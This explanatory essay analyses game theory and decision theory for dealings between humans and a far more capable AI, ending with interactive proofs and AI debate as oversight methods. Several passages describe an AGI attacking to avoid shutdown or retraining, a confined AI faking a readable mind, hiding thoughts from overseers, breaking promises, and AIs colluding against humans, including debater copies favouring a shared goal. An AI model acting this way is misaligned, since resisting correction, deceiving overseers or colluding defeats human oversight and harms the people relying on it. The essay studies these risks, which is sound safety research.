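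Thompson thinks humans would stay useful because of comparative advantage. A superintelligence could mine zinc better than humans, he argues, but its processing power would be worth more on problems such as interstellar engineering. The argument holds only if processing power is scarce, or if a simple mining robot costs more than a human does. Thompson also ignores the value of the land.

He also argues that a superintelligence would be patient, because it could keep backups and live indefinitely. But a long-lived agent can still have good reason to hurry. If it could double its resources every year, it would need 2 tons of zinc next year to make up for missing 1 ton now, so its discount factor δ could be no higher than 0.5. It would also discount the future if it expected a rival or the humans to shut it down.

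Another weakness of the credit case is that the game ends when humans deliver the zinc. Outside the model, a superintelligence strong enough to ignore all punishment could collect the zinc and then take back its payment. Humans who foresaw this would have no reason to accept the offer.

Thompson's use of "catastrophe" also excludes some outcomes that most people would consider catastrophic. He says that enslavement fits the case of the single ruler, and that a patient owner would give its slaves food, education and medical care if that raised their output. As a strategic principle, Olson's logic may apply to a superintelligence just as it does to a king, but it gives either one a reason to protect people only as far as their productivity requires, and no reason to protect those who are too old or ill to work.

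A self-sufficient superintelligence would have no such interest in human output, though it might still harm humans as a side effect of its activities. Thompson suggests that humans could pay it to do less damage, but it is hard to see what they would pay with, since it doesn't rely on anything they supply.

### Contract and property rights for AI systems

In all but his opening case, Thompson assumes that the superintelligence is already too strong for any government. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, consider an earlier stage, when either side could still defeat the other by striking first. They discuss artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, and assume that an AGI would have at least some goals that humans don't share.

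Under current law, an AI system is its developer's property. Salib and Goldstein argue that a developer will want to shut down or retrain an AGI whose goals only partly match the developer's. A system whose goals overlap 40% with the developer's is worth much less to the developer than a replacement whose goals overlap 80%. The AGI will want to prevent this because it can't achieve its current goals if it is shut down or retrained. Each side therefore has reason to disable the other first.

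They model this conflict as a prisoner's dilemma. The table uses the same payoffs as the earlier example and lists the humans' payoff first.

| | AGI attacks | AGI stays peaceful |
|---|---|---|
| Humans attack | 1, 1 | 5, 0 |
| Humans stay peaceful | 0, 5 | 3, 3 |

Each side does better by attacking, so both end up with 1 instead of 3.

Salib and Goldstein argue that threatening to punish an AGI for bad behaviour would deter it very little, because it already expects to be shut down. They also reject giving it a right not to be shut down. This might not work because humans couldn't credibly promise to respect the right as AI systems became more capable. The right would also benefit the AGI only at the humans' expense, so it often wouldn't make peace the better choice for both.

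"AI Rights for Human Safety" proposes giving AGIs the right to make contracts, hold property and sue for damages. Corporations already have these rights, although they aren't human and their goals often differ from the public's. Humans and AGIs could not make an enforceable contract not to destroy each other, because after a breach nobody would be left to sue. But courts could enforce small exchanges, such as computing power in return for a cure for a disease. Over billions of these exchanges, each side would gain more from keeping the other alive than from destroying it.

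If peace lets the two sides trade and trade adds *g* to each side's payoff, staying peaceful brings 3 + *g* when the other side is peaceful, and attacking still brings 5. If *g* is more than 2, neither side gains by attacking a peaceful opponent.

This makes peace possible but doesn't guarantee it, because a side that expects an attack still does better by attacking. Peace is the better choice for a side only if it thinks the probability that the other will stay peaceful is greater than 1/(*g* − 1). This threshold is one half if *g* is 3 and a tenth if *g* is 11, so a very profitable trading relationship can survive a lot of mistrust.

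Trade also has to be valuable to *both* sides. Suppose it adds 3 to the humans' payoff but only 1 to the AGI's. The AGI then gets 4 from peace and 5 from attacking peaceful humans, so it attacks regardless of what the humans do. Humans who see this will attack too, and both end up with 1, although the humans would have gained a great deal from peace. A growing capability gap could produce this result by making humans less useful to the AGI, or by raising the AGI's payoff from attacking, because a more capable attacker would lose less in the fight.

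Salib and Goldstein argue that humans may have something to sell for much longer than many people expect. They think humans may stay better than AGIs at some valuable activities, and may keep a comparative advantage even after losing that lead. But comparative advantage means only that some trade can benefit both sides, and in their model the gains from trade must outweigh what the AGI could get by attacking.

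Salib and Goldstein's doubt about the right not to be shut down applies to contract rights as well. Humans could later repeal those rights, and a strong enough AGI could stop obeying the courts. Salib and Goldstein can answer that neither side would want to give up a profitable trade. This is a good answer while the trade stays profitable, but it means that the two sides avoid conflict because they profit from trade, and that the legal rights mainly make those profits possible.

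The property rights that protected Sylvania protect only those who have property and keep it, so an AGI could displace humans without breaking any law. If it were much more productive than they were, it could outbid them for land, energy and water year after year. Each seller might be happy with the price, while people with nothing to sell faced rising costs for food and housing.

Salib and Goldstein accept that catastrophic conflict could still break out even if AGIs had the rights they propose. They see these rights as a foundation for imposing legal duties directly on AGIs. An AGI with property and contracts would have something to lose, so the threat of a fine could influence it, unlike an agent that already expected to be shut down. But like the rules of justice in Hume's account, these rights would give little protection to a side that could neither harm nor benefit the other.

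### When the more capable agents buy only from each other

Comparative advantage implies that some mutually beneficial trade is nearly always possible. Cai, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Superintelligence May be Useless*, reach nearly the opposite conclusion by modelling how money circulates. In their model, each agent divides its spending between its own products and other agents' products to get the highest average benefit over the long run. An agent keeps the money it spends on its own products, but money it spends elsewhere returns only if others buy from it.

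With two agents, buying from the other makes sense only if its product is at least twice as good per dollar as the buyer's own. Suppose agent A gets a benefit of 1 for each dollar it spends on its own product and 1.5 for each dollar it spends on agent B's, and B spends all its money on A's. If A also spends everything on B's product, each agent holds half the money on average, so A's benefit is 0.75. If A spends only on its own, it ends up with all the money and a benefit of 1. If B's product instead gave 3 per dollar, A would do better to buy it, for a benefit of 1.5. Cai and colleagues show that unless both agents can at least double their benefit per dollar by buying from each other, the only equilibrium is for neither to do so. Even when both can, refusing to trade remains an equilibrium.

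They then consider two highly capable AI agents and two less capable humans. Every buyer gets more for a dollar from either AI agent than from either human, so the AI agents buy only from themselves. Humans who bought from the AI agents would never earn that money back, and in the long run they would have nothing to spend. In every equilibrium, the two groups do not trade with each other, and the AI agents contribute nothing to human welfare.

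The model contradicts Ricardo's law because it fixes how much benefit each dollar buys. Sylvania could sell hot dogs to Freedonia, a more efficient country, by lowering its price until the offer was attractive. The humans in this model can't lower their price, so being worse at everything shuts them out of trade completely. The model also sets no limit on how much the AI agents can produce for themselves, whereas Freedonia benefits from trade because its workers' time is limited.

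In real markets, prices do fall, but a worker who has to buy her food can't go on accepting less than it costs. The model may therefore be fairly accurate for people whose labour is worth less than their upkeep, but inaccurate for people who can feed themselves from their own land and sell their spare time for whatever it will fetch. The model also leaves out seizure, so the humans who can't sell anything to the AI agents keep their money and go on trading with each other, as they could have if the AI agents had never existed.

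## Whether sharing a decision rule helps the weaker party

In Salib and Goldstein's model, humans and AGIs attack each other because each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does. Some decision theorists think two agents could avoid this outcome without trade or courts if both used the same decision rule and knew that they did. A decision rule is a procedure for choosing an action based on what an agent wants and believes. Two agents with entirely different goals can share a rule, so even an agent that cared nothing for humans might share one with them.

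### Cooperation between players who reason alike

In *Metamagical Themas*, Hofstadter (1985) describes a one-round prisoner's dilemma that he set for twenty friends in 1983. Each friend made a single choice, which applied to their games with all nineteen others. The payoffs matched the earlier examples but were in dollars, so each friend would get $57 if all cooperated and $19 if all defected.

Hofstadter hoped the players in his prisoner's dilemma would all cooperate. He argued that if reason gives one right answer to the dilemma, all rational players will reach it, just as two schoolchildren who have never met will both get 39 if they divide 507 by 13 correctly. The players will then either all cooperate and get $57 each, or all defect and get $19 each, so each should cooperate. Hofstadter calls players "superrational" if they reason this way and rely on one another to do so.

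Superrational players don't influence one another. Each treats her own choice as evidence of what the others will choose. Suppose a player thinks her opponent will cooperate with probability *c* if she cooperates and with probability *d* if she defects. Cooperating then pays her 3*c* on average and defecting pays 5*d* + (1 − *d*), so cooperating pays more if

3*c* > 1 + 4*d*.

If the two choices are unconnected, *c* equals *d* and defecting always pays more. If the players' choices match with the same probability whatever she chooses, cooperating pays more on average only when that probability is above 5/7, or about 71%.

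Fourteen of Hofstadter's twenty friends defected and got $43 each, while the six cooperators got $15 each. One defector, Sidney Nagel, said that his choice wouldn't affect anyone else's, so he might as well treat the others' choices as fixed. At least three of the cooperators chose for reasons other than Hofstadter's argument. One tossed a coin, one didn't want a magazine to record him as a defector, and one said he would feel better about money he had earned by cooperating. The argument may still hold for ideal reasoners, but Hofstadter's friends, whom he considered about equally bright, did not reason alike.

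A capability gap makes matching choices less likely. Hofstadter's argument requires players to recognise one another as equally able, and he traces the temptation to defect to a hope that the other player "might be dumber than you". A far more intelligent player would have good reason to hope this. Players of unequal ability can still reach the same answer to a question, as a professor and a schoolchild can when dividing 507 by 13, but it is difficult for one player to know that the other will.

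Greater intelligence can make cooperation harder. In a game that Hofstadter credits to Bob Wolf, twenty people each get $1,000 if nobody presses a button. If anyone presses it, those who pressed get $100 and the rest get nothing. A player who suspects that someone else might press has a reason to press too, and so does anyone who foresees that suspicion. Hofstadter thinks "amiable slowpokes" might do better than sharp logicians.

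### When only one player can predict the other

Suppose the stronger player in a prisoner's dilemma can predict the weaker one perfectly, but the weaker one can't predict the stronger. If the weaker player's choice doesn't depend on what the stronger player will do, the stronger player does best to defect, whatever it predicts.

The stronger player could instead adopt the policy of cooperating only if it predicts that the weaker player will cooperate. A weaker player who knew this would cooperate, and both would get 3. But she may have to guess. If she thinks the stronger player has this policy with probability *q* and will otherwise defect, she gets 3*q* on average by cooperating and 1 by defecting, so she should cooperate if *q* is above one third. Her guess would be the same whether or not the stronger player had the policy, so if she cooperates, the stronger player can get 5 instead of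 3 by defecting. She can prevent this only if she can tell which policy it actually has.

### Newcomb's problem

In Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969, the weaker party knows the predictor's policy. She faces an open box that contains $1,000 and a closed box. The predictor has put $1 million in the closed box if it expected her to take only that box, and nothing if it expected her to take both. The predictor has already left when she chooses.

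Causal decision theory compares actions by what they cause. Her choice can't change what is in the boxes, so she should take both and get $1,000 more than if she took only the closed box. Evidential decision theory compares actions by what they would be evidence for. Taking only the closed box is strong evidence that it contains $1 million, so she should do that. Functional decision theory selects the output of her decision procedure that would have the best results, including its effects through other people's predictions of it. By this standard, she should also take only the closed box, because the predictor filled the boxes by working out what her procedure would choose.

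The predictor doesn't have to be very accurate. If it is right with probability *p*, taking only the closed box pays $1,000,000*p* on average and taking both pays $1,000,000(1 − *p*) + $1,000, so taking one box pays more if *p* is above 50.05%. Fourny (2017) connects taking both boxes with Nash equilibrium's assumption that an agent's choice is independent of the past.

The weaker player wants to be unpredictable in matching pennies, but she gains from being predictable in Newcomb's problem because the predictor rewards people it expects to take one box. Predictability can also help her when she makes a promise. Suppose a farmer needs seed from a lender who can predict her perfectly. The seed would grow into 10 sacks of grain, of which she would owe him 4, and no court would enforce the debt. If she would keep all 10 at harvest, the lender foresees it and refuses, so she gets nothing. If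 she would repay him, he lends her the seed and she ends up with 6 sacks. Gauthier's constrained maximisers gain trust in a similar way.

Being predictable can also expose her to threats. Suppose the lender could threaten to burn down her barn unless she gave him 3 sacks, though burning it would leave him slightly worse off. He makes the threat if he foresees that she would hand them over, but has no reason to if he foresees that she would refuse.

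The table shows what each theory recommends after the other party has acted, assuming that the predictor is reliable, the parties deal with each other only once, and the lender carries out his threats.

| Situation | Causal | Evidential | Functional |
|---|---|---|---|
| The boxes are already filled | Take both | Take the closed box | Take the closed box |
| The farmer already has the seed | Keep all the grain | Keep all the grain | Repay |
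| The lender has already made the threat | Pay | Pay | Refuse |

Refusing to give in to threats protects the farmer only if the lender would gain nothing by burning the barn. If he wanted the land under it, he might burn it whatever she did. So a policy of refusing doesn't protect a weaker party from a stronger one that wants what the weaker party has.

Not everyone accepts that these gains make functional decision theory correct. *On Functional Decision Theory* discusses a version of Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes. Most people who take one box leave with $1 million and most who take both leave with $1,000, but the essay still calls taking both rational because it guarantees $1,000 more. This dispute is about what "rational" means, and a farmer who followed causal decision theory could still agree that she would be better off if she had bound herself to repay before the lender made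 his prediction.

### Programs that read each other's code

A computer program's policy can be read in its code, but a person's policy can't be inspected this way. In 2004, Moshe Tennenholtz studied games in which each player submits a program that can read the other player's program before choosing an action. A program equilibrium is a pair of programs such that neither player would gain by submitting a different one.

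Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, describes a program that cooperates if its opponent's code is identical to its own and otherwise defects. If both players submit this program in a prisoner's dilemma, each gets a payoff of 3, and a player who submitted anything else instead would get at most 1. This holds however much the players differ in intelligence, because a novice can copy the program as well as an expert can. But the program is fragile, because it defects against a version of itself that is written in another programming language or has an added comment.

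A program could simulate its opponent instead of comparing code, but two programs that simulate each other never finish. In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) avoided this problem with FairBot, a program that searches for a mathematical proof that its opponent will cooperate with it. FairBot cooperates if it finds a proof and defects if it doesn't. No opponent can exploit FairBot, provided that the logical system it uses never proves anything false.

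Two FairBots cooperate with each other, though it might seem that each would wait for the other and end up defecting. Critch asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what the two programs would do, and all of them got it wrong at first. The programs cooperate because of a theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955. If a logical system that includes basic arithmetic can prove "If X is provable, then X is true", it can also prove X.

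Call the programs Left and Right, and let X be the statement that both cooperate.

1. Suppose X is provable. Then there is a proof that Left cooperates and a proof that Right cooperates.
2. Left looks for a proof that Right cooperates, so it finds one and cooperates. Right does the same.
3. So if X is provable, X is true. The logical system can prove this conditional from the two programs' code.
4. By Löb's theorem, the system can therefore prove X.
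5. Each program finds a proof that the other cooperates, and both cooperate.

The first step assumes that X is provable only to establish the conditional, so the argument isn't circular. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) gives the same derivation for FairBot playing against itself. The two programs can be written in different languages and even use different logical systems, as long as both systems can prove enough of the same things.

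FairBot also cooperates with a program that always cooperates, although it would get 5 instead of 3 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues therefore prefer PrudentBot, which cooperates only if it can also prove that its opponent would defect against a program that always defects. PrudentBot cooperates with FairBot and with itself but exploits programs that always cooperate.

Barasz and colleagues defend PrudentBot's defection against unconditional cooperators by comparing such a cooperator to a cold virus. Someone with a cold can stay at home, which stops the virus from spreading, or go out and infect people. The virus could in theory mutate and make its host much sicker, but it doesn't. With suitable payoffs, this counts as cooperation, yet nobody feels obliged to return the favour by going out. Barasz and colleagues say it would be different if the virus could predict its host's behaviour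 and mutate accordingly, because people might then negotiate with it. By the same logic, a stronger party that reasoned like PrudentBot would not reciprocate if a weaker party cooperated unconditionally.

### How much computing power proof takes

Barasz and colleagues mostly assume that programs can search through proofs of any length, which no physical computer can do. Critch proves a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length and uses it to show that FairBots with limited searches can also cooperate. Both search limits have to be above a threshold that depends on the two programs. Each program also has to consider longer proofs when its opponent's code is longer, but with an efficient proof system, this extra length has to grow only slightly faster than the length of the code.

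The theorem sets no maximum for the ratio between the two limits. If both limits are above the threshold, the programs will cooperate even if one can consider proofs a billion times longer than the other can. Programs with equal limits will still defect if those limits are too low to complete any proof. Cooperation therefore depends on whether the weaker program has enough computing power to reason about its opponent, which becomes harder as the opponent's code gets longer.

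In practice, a proof search like this could take far too long. Critch limits the length of the proofs but not the time it takes to find them. Even with only two symbols, there are more than 10³⁰ strings of 100 characters, so a program can't try them all. The stronger party might be able to find the proof and give it to the weaker party, since checking a proof is usually much easier than finding one.

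Some willing cooperators may also be too hard to verify. Barasz and colleagues describe a series of programs called WaitFairBot, each of which requires a stronger logical system than the last to prove that it will cooperate. Any program of the type they study that defects against unconditional defectors will cooperate with only finitely many WaitFairBots. They warn that their results assume a perfectly reliable exchange of code, which humans' ability to read one another only remotely resembles.

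### Soares's argument that a shared rule is not enough

Nate Soares of MIRI, who helped develop functional decision theory, thinks some people misunderstand it. They hope that a superintelligence would leave humans a few stars because it would follow this theory or something like it, and agents that follow such theories cooperate with one another. In *Decision theory does not imply that we get to have nice things* (2022), Soares imagines a variant of Newcomb's problem in which both boxes contain money whatever the agent is going to choose. An agent that follows functional decision theory then takes both boxes. It would also defect against a rock with the word "cooperate" written on it, because the rock's behaviour doesn't depend on the agent's.

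Soares then considers humans who have something to offer, because they have confined an AI that wants only paperclips and could release it in return for half the universe. He assumes that it can't escape or manipulate them, although he thinks that in practice it would. The humans study the AI and decide there is a 50% chance that it will keep its promise. They release it because an expected quarter of the universe seems better than their alternatives. But they would also have released an AI that planned to break its promise, because it would have looked the same to them. The AI therefore gets twice as many paperclips by breaking its promise as by keeping it.

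For the bargain to work, the humans' decision has to depend on what this particular AI would do. If they would release only an AI they could truly understand, the AI would have a reason to make its mind readable, but a stronger reason to make it only *seem* readable. Soares suggests that the AI could hide a part of its mind that another superintelligence would notice and humans would miss. It could then cooperate with the superintelligence and betray the humans, while following the same decision rule with both.

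Soares adds that humans who could read an AI this well could probably build one that wanted to help them, and wouldn't need the bargain. This is plausible but not certain, because checking that a program will keep a simple promise may be easier than writing a program that is good in general. He replies that the promise wouldn't be simple, since the humans would have to specify what they wanted done with their half of the universe.

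A commenter on Soares's essay describes how AIs that can predict each other might bargain at humans' expense. Suppose humans refuse to release an AI that wants paperclips unless it gives them half the universe, and a rival laboratory will soon release one that wants staples. The paperclip AI can refuse the terms and stay confined if, in return, the staple AI will turn three quarters of the universe into paperclips. Both AIs do better than if the first had accepted, and humans get nothing. The example assumes that the two AIs can predict each other well enough to make this deal without communicating. If they can, a decision rule shared among the stronger parties makes the weaker party worse off.

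Another commenter accepts that decision theory won't get humans half the universe, but objects that Soares hasn't ruled out a much smaller share, between a millionth and a trillionth. Soares replies that even one star system would make a lot of paperclips, so the AI would give it up only if there were some real chance that the humans' decision to release it had depended on whether it would give them something in return. He thinks a superintelligence could study the humans and become almost certain that their decision hadn't depended on this, with evidence equivalent to about 75 coin tosses, or odds of roughly 4 × 10²² to 1. The objection is stronger if the AI has some other reason to be generous, such as slight concern for humans, but then that reason protects them rather than the shared decision rule.

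One commenter speculates that a more developed theory might tell an agent to choose as if it didn't yet know which agent it was. That would resemble Rawls's veil of ignorance, and could give a superintelligence a reason to treat humans well. The commenter admits the idea may be crazy.

Yudkowsky once argued that intelligent players would cooperate in one-off dilemmas because less intelligent players would otherwise foresee their defection. When a commenter on Soares's essay reminded him of this, he replied that by the less intelligent players he had meant ones who lacked one particular computing ability but could otherwise simulate their opponents faithfully, not ones as limited as humans. His argument therefore applies to a capability gap only if the weaker party can still model the stronger one.

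### The advantage of being unable to yield

The weaker party might do better by binding itself than by trying to understand the stronger party. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling argued that a bargainer can gain by losing the ability to give way. Suppose a buyer values a house at $20,000 and makes an enforceable bet under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Any higher price would cost him more than the house is worth to him. If the seller would rather accept $16,000 than lose the sale, being cleverer than the buyer won't get him a higher price.

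Making a simple commitment could suit a less intelligent party, because others can easily verify it. A more intelligent party might find it harder to prove that its commitment had no hidden exception. But the stronger party can try the same tactic. Suppose a strong farmer and a weak farmer have to agree on how to divide 10 sacks of grain, and each can stay flexible or commit to taking 8. The table lists the strong farmer's share first.

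| | Weak farmer commits | Weak farmer stays flexible |
|---|---|---|
| Strong farmer commits | 0, 0 | 8, 2 |
| Strong farmer stays flexible | 2, 8 | 5, 5 |

If one farmer commits first and the other sees it, the other does better to accept 2 sacks than to get nothing, so both want to commit first. If neither can see what the other is doing, the only equilibrium in which they behave alike has each committing with probability 3/5. They then both get nothing 36% of the time, and average 3.2 sacks each instead of 5.

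A faster party would usually win a race to commit, but its commitment is useful only if the slower party notices and understands it in time. The weaker party could also commit without looking at what the stronger one has done. If the stronger party foresees this, it has to choose between accepting 2 sacks and getting nothing. It might still refuse, to avoid encouraging others to try the same thing. Soares expects a superintelligence to treat threats this way, and argues that people who make a threat because it *might* work have already lost.

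Greater intelligence would not necessarily prevent such a clash. *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* distinguishes the strategy that turns out best from the one that is best given what an agent knows when it chooses. Each side may choose the best strategy given what it knows and still end up in a conflict, which leaves both worse off than some agreement would have.

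### What a shared rule can narrow

A shared decision rule can make two parties' outcomes more equal, without changing the gap in their capabilities, if the weaker party can verify the stronger one's conduct or if their choices are correlated closely enough. In a prisoner's dilemma where the stronger player would otherwise have exploited the weaker, such a rule changes the payoffs from 5 for the stronger and 0 for the weaker to 3 each.

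The result may be less equal in games with more than one way to cooperate. Barasz and colleagues point out that programs like FairBot turn such games into bargaining problems but don't solve those problems. Two farmers who used such programs might agree to work together but still have to settle whether the weak one gets 4 sacks or 6.

The agreement could also break down even if the stronger party keeps the same rule. Critch's result requires the weaker program to consider longer proofs as its opponent's code grows. If that code keeps growing and the weaker party can't consider long enough proofs, it may eventually be unable to verify a promise that the stronger party still intends to keep.

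## How a weaker party can check or predict a stronger one

A weaker party that can't read a stronger one's code may still be able to check its claims. In 1985, the computer scientists Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced interactive proofs, in which a verifier with limited computing power questions a prover that has unlimited computing power and may be lying. The proof must allow an honest prover to convince the verifier of any true claim, while leaving any prover only a small probability of convincing it of a false one.

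### Testing a claim with secret coin tosses

The usual example uses graphs, which are sets of points with lines joining some of them. Two graphs are isomorphic if renaming the points of one turns it into the other. A prover can show that two graphs are isomorphic by supplying the renaming, which the verifier checks line by line. Showing that no renaming works is harder. Two graphs with 20 points each have about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ possible renamings, and nobody knows a type of short written proof that works for every non-isomorphic pair.

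If the prover claims that two graphs are not isomorphic, the verifier can test the claim with a guessing game:

1. The verifier tosses a coin in private to choose one of the two graphs.
2. It renames the points of that graph at random and sends the result to the prover.
3. The prover says which graph the verifier chose.
4. If the answer is wrong, the verifier rejects the claim. Otherwise it plays another round.

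If the graphs are not isomorphic, a prover with enough computing power always answers correctly. If they are isomorphic, the scrambled graph could have come from either, so the prover has to guess and passes each round with probability 1/2. It passes 20 rounds with probability 1/2²⁰, less than one in a million. Someone who can't tell two wines apart could use the same method to test an expert who says she can.

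Greater intelligence doesn't help a lying prover, because the scrambled graph contains no information about the coin toss. As in matching pennies, this protection lasts only while the toss stays hidden, since a prover that saw it would pass every round.

Many other questions have interactive proofs. IP is the class of questions that a verifier can settle this way in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. PSPACE is the class that a computer can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. In 1990, Adi Shamir completed a proof that the two classes are the same. So a weak verifier can check an unlimited prover's answers to questions that the verifier could probably never answer alone, such as who wins a board game of limited length if both sides play perfectly.

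A verifier can check a more powerful prover's claim by asking about a series of related formulas. *Is Quantum Mechanics Falsifiable?* (2012) explains that a prover that lies about the original question has to keep lying to stay consistent, until it lies about something simple enough for the verifier to check. *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) notes that some statements have interactive proofs that are exponentially shorter than their shortest known ordinary proofs.

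The verifier can't make the prover help. If the prover stays silent, the verifier learns nothing, but silence can't convince it of a false claim. The theorem also assumes that the verifier makes no mistakes, which is a strong assumption for a human. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) drops this assumption and bases its guarantees on how often a check passes a false claim and how often the human carries out the check wrongly.

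If the verifier in the graph game misreads one answer in ten at random, an honest prover passes all 20 rounds only 12% of the time. The verifier can fix this by playing 100 rounds and accepting the claim if at least 70 answers seem correct. An honest prover will almost always reach 70, while a lying one will do so about once in 25,000 attempts. But this works only if the mistakes are random. Playing more rounds may not help against a more intelligent prover that can foresee or provoke the verifier's mistakes.

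### Debate between two stronger parties

The proof that IP equals PSPACE turns a computation into algebra, but many questions depend at some point on human judgement, which nobody can write as a formula. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed adding a second strong party to handle such questions. Two AI systems play a zero-sum game in which each gives an answer, they take turns making short statements, and a human judge decides who won. The proposal depends on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie.

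In an example from Irving and colleagues, Alice and Bob debate where the judge should go on holiday, with Alice arguing for Alaska and Bob for Bali. Alice objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that the express service takes only two weeks. The judge now has to consider only one fact about passports instead of every fact about every destination. Irving and colleagues compare this to Go, where a novice can't evaluate a champion's move but can count the score after two champions have finished the game.

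Debate can also settle a calculation that is far too long for the judge. Suppose Alice claims there are 170 prime numbers below 1,000, when there are 168. She has to say how many are in each half of the range. Her two numbers must add up to 170, so at least one is false, and Bob points to a false one. Alice then splits that half in the same way, and so on. After about ten rounds, only one number is in dispute, and the judge checks whether it is prime. For all numbers of up to 100 digits, this takes about 333 rounds, whereas the best method Irving and colleagues cite for counting the primes directly would take roughly 10⁵⁰ steps.

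The table shows how the range of questions grows with the length of the debate, assuming the judge is a polynomial-time program and the debaters play perfectly.

| What the judge sees | Class of questions it can settle |
|---|---|
| Only the question | P (it can find the answer itself) |
| An answer with evidence | NP (it can check the evidence) |
| A claim and one rebuttal | Σ₂P |
| A number of statements that grows polynomially with the question | PSPACE |

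Irving and colleagues call these results analogies, because human judges are not programs and real AI systems don't play perfectly. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) shows that a judge may need to read very little of a debate. If a circuit with *s* logic gates can answer the question, the judge needs to read at most log₂ *s* + 3 bits, which is about 33 bits for a billion gates.

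### Flaws that neither side can find

Irving and colleagues assumed that both debaters have unlimited computing power. If they don't, a liar can win with an argument whose flaw the opponent can't find. Suppose a number is the product of two very large secret primes. A quick test shows that it isn't prime, but nobody knows a fast way to find its factors. Alice claims that the number is prime, divides the possible factors into ten ranges, and says that none of the ranges contains a factor. Bob knows that she is wrong about at least one range but can't tell which. If he challenges a range that contains no factor, she wins.

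The judge could run the quick test in this case, but other questions may not have one. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) reports that arguments like Alice's also arose naturally in earlier experiments.

A 2024 protocol called doubly-efficient debate avoids the problem by making the debaters write out the whole argument in steps a human could judge. An honest debater can then win with a feasible amount of work, and the judge still checks only a small part of the argument. But the full argument may be extremely long. For a large piece of software, it would have to explain why every part of the code works.

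Prover-estimator debate is designed to avoid writing everything out. Alice, the prover, divides her claim into subclaims, and Bob, the estimator, gives the probability that each is true. Alice then picks a subclaim and says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low. They repeat this with smaller and smaller subclaims until a human judges the last one.

Suppose Alice makes ten subclaims, one of which is false, and neither she nor Bob knows which. Bob gives each a 10% chance of being false. Alice will probably pick a true one, so Bob's estimate will be off by only 10 percentage points. If she does the same in the next round, his estimate will be off by about 1 point. Her reward depends on the size of his error, so hiding the flaw from both of them gains her very little.

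Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that Bob can limit a dishonest Alice's gains in this way without much more computing power than she has. But his workload includes a factor of 2^(3*q*), where *q* is the number of subclaims she makes at a time. This factor is 64 for two subclaims and about a billion for ten, so the protocol suits arguments that break into only a few subclaims at each step.

An honest Alice must also know the answer to every subclaim, and her argument must be stable, meaning that small doubts about the subclaims don't add up to a large doubt about the conclusion. Formally, an argument is ρ-stable if an error probability of at most ε in each subclaim makes the conclusion wrong with probability at most ρε.

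Suppose two thirds of the studies of a drug show that it works. A quarter of these favorable studies would have to be wrong to remove the majority, so ρ is 4. If a conclusion depends on 100 steps that must all be right, ρ is 100, and a 1% doubt about each step could leave the conclusion completely in doubt. The protocol rejects unstable arguments even when they are true, because it can't distinguish them from false ones. A July 2026 version of the paper corrects an error in an earlier preprint's definition of stability, which had affected the main theorem.

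Stability also affects the reward an honest Alice can expect. The theorem guarantees her an average of at least 1/ρ^(*d*+1), where *d* is the number of times the argument breaks into smaller pieces. If ρ is 4 and *d* is 5, the guaranteed minimum is only 1/4,096, which might be too weak a signal to train an AI system.

These theorems allow any gap between the judge and the debaters, but the debaters have to be close in ability. A superintelligence with no near equal could debate a copy of itself. However, the theory assumes that each debater tries to win, and the two copies might care more about a shared goal than about winning. In practice, the gap between judge and debaters seems to matter too. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites experiments in which oversight succeeded less often as the overseen system grew stronger.

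### Values and the open-ended world

*Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) points out that the theory generally assumes questions whose answers someone can certify. Many important claims can't be certified. Irving and colleagues note that two debaters can't usefully argue about whether a coin landed heads if nobody ever reveals the coin. Forecasts have the same problem until the events happen. Debaters could simulate a physical process step by step, but splitting the process in half, as Alice split the range of numbers, works only if the process has no randomness.

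There is also no known protocol for checking a claim such as "This plan will not seriously harm anyone in the next fifty years", because nobody can list everything that might happen. *Advanced agent properties*, an article on Arbital, an online encyclopedia of AI safety, gives the example of someone in the 11th century looking at the blueprint for an air conditioner. They might not recognise it as a way to cool a room, because they don't know the physical laws it uses. They could still switch on the machine and feel the cold air. A weaker party can sometimes check a result without understanding the method, but trying out a plan is a poor way to check it if failure would be irreversible.

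Claims about values raise a different difficulty. Debate theory usually models human judgement as an oracle, a black box that answers each question yes or no. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026), for example, looks for protocols that consult the oracle as rarely as possible. The theory treats the oracle's answers as true, which is reasonable for a question such as whether a function in a program returns 7.

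Suppose the question is whether to flood a village to supply a city with power. The debaters can establish how many people would lose their homes and how much electricity the dam would produce. But if two judges accept all these facts and still disagree about whether the dam is worth it, debate can't show which of them is right. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), which used mathematical problems, also warns that tasks involving value judgements may behave differently. Even a correct answer might not come with reasons the villagers could accept, which is a problem of public justification.

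### Predicting who will win

When a weaker party can't check a stronger one's claims, it may still be able to predict what the stronger one will achieve. The science fiction writer Vernor Vinge tried to write a story about a human with artificially increased intelligence, and his editor replied that no one could write it. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* states more generally that in domains too complicated for perfect play, less intelligent agents can't predict the exact moves of more intelligent ones.

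One example is Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Anyone who could predict all its moves could play as well as it did by making those moves. Its programmers couldn't predict all its moves, but they knew it would try to win, and they could be confident that it would beat an ordinary player.

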